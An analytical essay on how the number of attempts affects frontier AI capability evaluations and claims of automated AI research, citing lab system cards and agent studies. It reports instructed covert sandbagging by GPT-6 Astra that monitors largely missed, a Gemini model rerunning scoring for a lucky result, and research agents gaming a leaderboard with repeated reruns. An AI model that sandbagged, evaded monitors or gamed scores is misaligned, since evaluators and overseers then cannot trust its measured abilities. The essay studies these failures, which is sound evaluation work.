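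The calculation also assumes that attempts fail independently. A broken tool could make all of them fail, and so could sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on a software benchmark and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught none of the cases, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by the model. These results don't show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

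Even a small chance of sandbagging limits what failures can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would deliberately fail every attempt. Ten failures then make danger 12 times less likely instead of 32, and no number of failures can make it more than 20 times less likely. At that point, reading the transcripts helps more than running more attempts. Google checked samples of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for bugs, tool failures and sandbagging. It found no sandbagging, though in some transcripts the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment.

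### Best-of-16 on AI research tasks

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous research ability using RE-Bench, leaving out two of its seven tasks because they need internet access. The agent had 32 hours per task, split into 16 attempts of two hours each. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the highest score in each sample. On the Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent can't see its score, Google averaged the scores instead.

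Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as Google's earlier 2.5 models on most RE-Bench tasks and roughly twice as high on two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. Its overall score was still "substantially below the alert threshold", a lower score meant to warn that a model is approaching a risk threshold. Google used the mean for one of the two improved tasks and the maximum for the other, so taking the best of several attempts doesn't explain all of the improvement. Google also inferred that a model so far from the automation level couldn't yet substantially accelerate AI progress. RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a low score is better evidence against broad research ability than a high score would be for it.

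Taking the maximum suits a test meant to rule out danger, but 24 attempts are not many for estimating that maximum. If the same run can appear more than once in a sample, as is usual with this method, 88% of samples contain at least one of the three best runs, so the published score depends mostly on those three. If the agent achieves a breakthrough once in a hundred attempts, there is about a 79% chance that it would not occur in any of the 24.

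Google also sets its limit in hours, while its automation threshold is about cost. At the prices in the earlier example, 32 hours of a researcher's time would cost $4,800, enough to pay for 80 attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 80 is about 0.66 standard deviations higher than the best of 16. That difference would probably not have changed the verdict on a model far below the alert threshold, but it could for a model just under it.

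The mean has a different weakness on the Scaling Law Experiment. Averaging sixteen two-hour attempts only estimates what the agent can do in two hours, not what it can do with its full 32-hour budget. A single 32-hour attempt might do much better, even if the agent never saw its score, so it would be the fairer test for ruling out danger.

Luck also raises maximum scores. In one RE-Bench transcript, Gemini 3 Pro noted that it had time to run the scoring program once more and might "get a lucky low validation loss". Google lists this as an example of reward hacking, gaining a score without doing the intended work.

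### One success in up to 200 attempts

Google's cybersecurity tests allow many more attempts. The agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a computer system or solving a similar problem. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. It now allows more attempts than it did for its older models, to detect successes on tasks that a model rarely solves.

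| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Chance of a "solve" if 1% of attempts succeed | Highest success rate that is still plausible if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% | 26% to 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | 39% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% | 1.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the number of attempts, and the last uses the same 95% standard as before. They show how much the meaning of "solved" can depend on that number. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will usually count as having solved a challenge if it gets 200 attempts, but usually won't if it gets ten.

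Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the 2.5 models. It had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the improvement. Longer attempts and additional tools may explain part of it. Google accepts that such changes prevent a strict comparison, but it prioritizes measuring the newest model well because older models are further from the thresholds.

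On two of the 11 challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and, to be cautious, counted both as solved. Counting doubtful successes is sensible in a test meant to rule out danger, but it would be too generous in a claim about what the model can do.

Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the alert threshold by solving eleven challenges. Google doesn't report how often the model solved each one, so it could have solved a given challenge anywhere from once in 75 attempts to every time. That difference would matter to an attacker, and it should matter to anyone deciding how urgent the alert is.

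### A score without a stated k

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had not reached the High level in self-improvement. It gave the model five kinds of test: finding bugs in research experiments, writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model through further training, and entering machine-learning competitions.

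The debugging test comes closest to OpenAI's daily work. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold, but it doesn't say in its description of the test how many attempts Astra had or how it combined them.

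Without knowing k, we can't tell whether 78.05% is weak or strong evidence that Astra lacks the ability. If Astra had one attempt per bug, some of its nine failures may be bad luck. For example, if it had a 20% chance of fixing each of those nine bugs on any further attempt, four more attempts would fix about five of them on average and raise the share solved at least once to 91%. If 78.05% is already the share solved at least once in many attempts, the nine failures are much better evidence that those bugs are beyond the model.

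OpenAI is more explicit about attempts in its cybersecurity tests. On SRE-Bench, which requires working out what a program does without its source code, it reports both pass@1 and pass@4, and counts the computing power used in all four attempts. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI combines the progress made across five attempts at each flaw.

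The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported two kinds of result for another of its tests. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were six of ten and 27%. Astra therefore solved one and a half times as many scenarios, but its average success rate was more than twice as high. Publishing both results shows that much of the improvement is in how often the model succeeds, which the number of solved scenarios only partly reflects.

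When OpenAI tests its safeguards with n attacks, Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This measure, pass^k, follows from the same reasoning as pass@k in a test for dangerous abilities. An attacker needs only one success, so the evaluator should score dangerous abilities by the best attempt and safeguards by the worst.

The self-improvement tests use few resources by a leading developer's standards. In the test of further training, the agent gets one graphics processor and five hours, half the time the full benchmark allows. By contrast, when OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into a well-protected browser, they let it use up to 64 helper agents, and its first success took 29 hours. OpenAI warns that all its tests show only the minimum a model might be able to do. A model that fails in five hours on one processor may be harmless when a hobbyist runs it,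 but OpenAI can use far more resources.

### When models pass the tests

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, which are versions saved during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran the agent tests several times on each snapshot and considered every score. Many of its published results for dangerous abilities come from the highest-scoring snapshot. If snapshots differ mainly by chance, choosing the highest scorer raises the result in the same way as allowing extra attempts, and it errs on the side of caution.

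For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports some AI research tests by best result and others by average:

| Test | Summary used | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Highest threshold listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for a processor | Best speedup | 431 times | 449 times | 300 times |
| Speeding up language-model training, easy version | Average speedup | 70 times | 69 times | 4 times |
| Speeding up language-model training, hard version | Average speedup | 8 times | 14 times | 4 times |
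| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Highest score | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 |
| Time-series forecasting | Error, lower is better | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | Pass rate on complex tests | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% |

Anthropic designed these as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked the skills it would probably need to speed up research substantially. This reasoning is strongest when the score is the best of many attempts, because the average can fall below the threshold even if a few attempts are excellent. For the training tests, it hardly matters whether the best or the average is used, since even the averages are far above the threshold.

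The number of attempts could matter for the two thresholds that Opus 5 missed. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had an error of 4.78 on forecasting, comfortably within the threshold that Opus 5 missed. Opus 5 is the stronger model overall, so its failure may reflect an unlucky attempt or a poor approach to this task more than a lack of ability. Readers can't judge this without the number of attempts, which Anthropic's table doesn't give.

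Anthropic no longer relies on this suite because recent models exceed nearly all its thresholds. The tests could rule out the risk when a model failed them, but passing them doesn't show that a model can replace a research staff. Allowing more attempts (a larger k) causes this problem sooner, because models begin to pass while they still rarely succeed.

Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their research and engineering, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This evidence reflects the model's typical work, including the failures people had to fix, so it suits a threshold about replacing a whole staff. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic publishes only part of it for competitive reasons.

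For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research job with current or near-future tools. If those 16 were a random sample, the standard used for failed attempts would still allow for up to 17% of all employees thinking it could. Some of the 16 did think the model might already be close to that level with sufficiently powerful supporting software. On the processor-code test, an experimental set-up performed more than twice as well as the standard one. A hundred attempts with mediocre software might therefore miss an ability that one attempt with better software would reveal.

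Anthropic's biology tests show two more ways the choice of summary affects a verdict. In one test, Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at modelling and designing RNA sequences, then compared its average score with the scores of 57 skilled people. The lower benchmark is the 75th percentile of the human scores, and the higher one is the best human score. Opus 5 passed the lower one.

The higher benchmark compares a typical attempt by the model with the best of 57 human attempts. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the top score among 57 is about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean. A model whose attempts were as good and as varied as the human ones would fall short by that much on average, and even its best of eight would average only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Failing this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot match a very good specialist.

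In the second case, Anthropic relied on only three runs. It asked Claude Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a close relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. One Opus 5 run delivered 17 after giving up part of the goal, and the other delivered nothing. Anthropic used this comparison as part of its case that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing new biological weapons.

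The comparison of success rates proves little on its own, because a model that completes such a project half of the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. But according to the logs, Opus 5 got stuck in both runs checking its own work instead of producing designs, and a repeated fault is better evidence of a real weakness than two unexplained failures would be. Anthropic notes that it hasn't run these experiments at scale.

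### False alarms

The main objection to a large k is that, with enough attempts, almost any model will succeed once. A developer could then spend money on safeguards it doesn't need, delay a useful product, or get so used to alarms that it ignores a real one. The dangerous model and the safe one from the earlier example, with success rates of 30% and 1%, show the trade-off:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous model escapes | Safe model sets off the alarm |
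|---|---|---|
| Any success in 1 attempt | 70% | 1% |
| Any success in 5 attempts | 17% | 5% |
| Any success in 10 attempts | 2.8% | 10% |
| Any success in 20 attempts | 0.08% | 18% |
| Any success in 75 attempts | Almost never | 53% |
| At least 2 successes in 20 attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| At least 5 successes in 75 attempts | Almost never | 0.1% |

The objection is right about the rule that any success counts. Beyond about 20 attempts, that rule catches hardly any more dangerous models of this kind and raises many more false alarms. The fault lies in the rule, though, because with 75 attempts and an alarm only at five successes, both missed dangerous models and false alarms become very rare. Setting that threshold requires a clear idea of which success rate is dangerous. If even 1% is dangerous, because the user can easily and reliably find the one good result, then the model in the last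 column isn't safe.

With the any-success rule, the best number of attempts depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the evaluators start by assuming a 10% chance of danger. If a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, four attempts give the lowest expected loss. The best number rises to 17 if a missed danger is 100 times as bad, and to 24 if it is 1,000 times as bad. So even very high stakes don't justify hundreds of attempts by themselves. The better reason to allow hundreds is that even a low success rate would be dangerous.

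An alarm can also lead to a second test rather than straight to expensive safeguards. Suppose the evaluators make ten attempts and, if any succeeds, make 20 more, treating the model as dangerous only if at least two of the 20 succeed. A safe model would then be wrongly treated as dangerous 0.16% of the time, compared with 10% for the first test alone, and testing it would take only 12 attempts on average. But the procedure would miss a dangerous model 3.6% of the time instead of 2.8%.

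Google's alert thresholds work in much the same way. An alert means that a model may reach the risk threshold before the next full assessment, and it leads to a closer look by internal and external experts. After Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, Google gave it 13 new ones that simulate full multi-stage attacks. The model completed none, and Google concluded that it was below the risk threshold.

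The second test has to allow as many attempts as the first, or it will clear models that it shouldn't. Google gives 75 as the number of attempts for Gemini 3 Pro. If the model failed that many times at each new challenge, its success rate on any of them is unlikely to be above 4%. With only five failed attempts at each, rates of up to 45% would still have been plausible. The new challenges were also harder, so failing them doesn't mean that the first alarm was false. The results show that the model could do many of the separate steps of an attack but couldn't yet join them together, which is roughly what an early warning should detect.

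Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, so Google would learn little from another model reaching it. The framework lets Google change an alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the risk threshold. Changing it can make the alert useful again, but a developer that raised the threshold after every alert would never have to act on one. Avoiding action would be harder if the developer decided in advance which follow-up test to run, how many attempts to allow and how many successes to require.

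If the follow-up leaves doubt, Google's policy is to label the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (CCL is its term for a risk threshold) and apply safeguards accordingly. Google initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis showed that it had not.

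## Which score could support a claim that AI research has been automated?

A developer that can't rule out a danger adds safeguards in case the danger is real. A company that announces it has automated AI research needs stronger evidence, because it is claiming that its systems already do the work. "Automated" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| An AI system produced a research result | One valid success, with the number of attempts |
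| AI can do a researcher's work at comparable cost | Usable results per total budget, counting failed attempts and people's time |
| AI research proceeds without people | The single-attempt score of the whole system, which has to choose among its own attempts, and the share of its failures that it notices |

Some developers have submitted papers by their AI systems to peer review to show that the systems produced research results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two cases. Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to blind review at a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reports that the ACL 2025 conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

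Readers can judge the AI Scientist's result because they know it was one of three submissions. But a developer could submit many cheap papers and announce only the acceptances. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will get in. This is a real concern because reviewers' decisions are noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Acceptance is therefore imperfect evidence that even the accepted paper is valid.

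To show that AI can do a researcher's work at comparable cost, a company would have to count everything it spent to get usable results, including the hours people spent instructing the agents and choosing and checking their results. It would also have to test the whole range of a researcher's work, because agents that write excellent code but choose poor experiments can't replace a researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect automation in practice, and proposes tracking other figures, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. That share rises when a company shifts spending from wages to computing, but also when agents make more failed attempts, so a reader would still need to know what the money produced.

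A system that works without people may make a hundred internal attempts at each question. If it picks the best attempt itself, its best-of-100 score is the single-attempt score of a larger system. But it also has to detect when none of the hundred is any good. Suppose two systems each work on ten questions. One returns four sound papers and reports that it failed on the other six. The other returns ten papers, of which four are sound. Both succeed 40% of the time, but somebody has to find the second system's six bad papers before anyone relies on them.

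*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both AI agents and people miss.

### Choices that people make along the way

Suppose a project depends on ten decisions, such as which hypothesis to test, which data to use and whether to believe a result. For each decision, an agent proposes one or more options, each with an independent 60% chance of being sound. One unsound choice ruins the project. The researcher in charge can always recognise a sound option.

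| Options per decision | Project succeeds if the researcher chooses | Project succeeds if the choice is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.6% |

When a researcher chooses among four of the agent's options at each of ten decisions, the project succeeds 77% of the time, and the agent can still produce every hypothesis, line of code and sentence of the paper. Without the researcher's choices, the project almost always fails. "AI wrote the entire paper" would be true in both cases. If the choices took only an hour, the agent might well do a researcher's work at comparable cost, but it would be wrong to say that the research was done without people.

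Real researchers make mistakes, so they would add less than this example suggests. A company can measure their contribution by letting the system make the choices itself and seeing how far its success rate falls.

People also select among attempts in less obvious ways. A researcher who stops an agent that is pursuing a hopeless idea and tells it to start again has given it another attempt. A manager who starts twelve projects and later describes only the two that worked is also selecting among attempts.

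### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a budget or a number of attempts. On a literal reading, a system that occasionally finishes such a task would qualify. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system, and the company doesn't claim that its research proceeds without them.

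Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 hours of agent time for every hour of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher by usage was using over $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing power had grown too.

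eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. Ten agents that each work for an hour and fail add as much to it as ten that succeed, so these figures are not benchmark scores at any k. The kind of work also matters, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

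OpenAI's success rates are closer to a single-attempt score. The company used an AI agent to classify whether researchers' tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without intervention.

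Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so the measured rate may understate how many tasks agents could have done alone. But researchers choose what to delegate and probably favour tasks they expect agents to do well, which raises the rate. Interventions also matter more for some claims than for others. An agent that needs five minutes of advice to save a researcher six hours of work may be worth far more than it costs, but it is not doing research without people.

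OpenAI's announcement and Ramez Naam's estimate can both be accurate because they use different standards. OpenAI's definition requires only that the system can do tasks of a few days. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, which is one-ninetieth of three eight-hour days.

Many human interns wouldn't succeed four times in five on a three-day task either, and agents that fail often can still save money where their work is cheap to check. Naam's figure is therefore a better reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents can work unsupervised than to doubt that they save researchers time.

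### Anthropic's automation index

Later in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

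More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at a level where Claude either collaborates or leads, and none of it had reached AL5. That level would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use, all without human involvement.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. The index therefore estimates how people and Claude divide the work, not how often Claude succeeds. If a researcher starts 20 attempts from the same prompt, discards 19 and posts the best one on Slack, the record could look the same as if the agent had succeeded on its first attempt. Supervision at AL4 can include choosing among attempts in this way.

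Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They could have been working on 30,000 different problems or making 30 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Neither the 30,000 nor the 26% is a single-attempt, best-of-k or pass^k score, and neither can be converted into one.

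Outside evidence suggests that AI can speed up research a great deal while people remain in charge of it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

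Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to treat such reports as a measure of research progress, even though the two figures cover different periods and measure different things. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary posted by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish and reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the basis for this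 conclusion.

### Agents with a leaderboard

Controlled studies make it easier to see how many attempts a result took and who chose among them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

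Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor, and post the result to a shared leaderboard. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and a separate check disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

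For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per fault. If the agents worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours, they tried about 20 methods in those first 6.4 hours. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average, or about 27 methods at the same pace. Researchers might have done much better if they too could have tried 27 versions and seen the scores.

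Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that the agents' best score is "biased upwards" because it is the maximum of many noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The researchers therefore tested the agents' methods again. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests are good evidence that the improvements were real, but they don't make the comparison with people any fairer.

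A comparison of total budgets favours the agents. At $4 an hour each for model use, five agents cost $960 over 48 hours. The researchers were paid $150 an hour and spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which comes to at most about $5,100 per fault. Training 150 models for half an hour each adds 75 processor-hours to the agents' cost, but each hour would have to cost about $55 to close the gap. This comparison leaves out the time spent evaluating models and the work of building and validating the benchmarks. For a fault that already has good benchmarks, though, using agents looks cheaper than paying researchers, even when it takes 150 methods to find the best one.

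The agents also needed few human decisions once the work had begun. The leaderboard ranked their methods, and a fixed rule used scores on the unseen benchmark to pick one of the leaders for further testing. Chen and colleagues started 30 more runs from the human ideas, and these performed about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Within this narrow task, the system could choose both its direction and the winning method, but people had already decided what counted as success.

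An agent judged by its best score has a reason to gamble. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed across all runs. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its notes. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

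In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This shows that an AI system can do a useful piece of a leading developer's work. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit and selected the best result by its score on it, so the model might score lower on a new audit.

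### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research that has no leaderboard. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, then asked original authors to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for computing, and web access.

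The two reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring the persona paper 2 and the data paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering well, fixing faulty processors and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then defended the ones that remained. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

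Two graded failures are weak evidence about a success rate, because at the 95% confidence level they are consistent with a rate as high as 78%. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, but they thought two pilots were too poor to send to the reviewers, and another run repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat had much the same faults, including weak experiments and no new contribution. The reviewers' specific objections and the recurring faults are better evidence of a real weakness than the number of rejections.

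People intervened three times in the main runs, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. These changes should have helped the agents, which makes the rejections more convincing. The reviewers could have been biased against the papers, because they knew an AI had written them and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can judge them.

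The agents noticed that their work was poor. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. The task required them to submit a paper even if the project failed, and a better design might have let them abandon it.

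The study doesn't show what the best of many attempts would look like. The two main runs each used less than half of their $3,000 budget, so 50 similar runs would cost under $75,000 in model use. If one in 50 produced a good paper, a developer would still have to find it. The AI reviewer might identify it, but it has only reviewed bad papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it may be able to recognise quality or may reject everything.

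The same model therefore beat the ideas of 28 researchers when it could see a score and failed to produce an acceptable paper when it couldn't. How much this limits the automation of AI research depends on how much of the research has a trustworthy score. If developers can make most of their progress by improving known measures, agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study could do a large share of the work. If progress depends on deciding what to measure and when to give up on an idea, people will keep doing the selecting for longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know which is closer to the truth at the leading companies. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.
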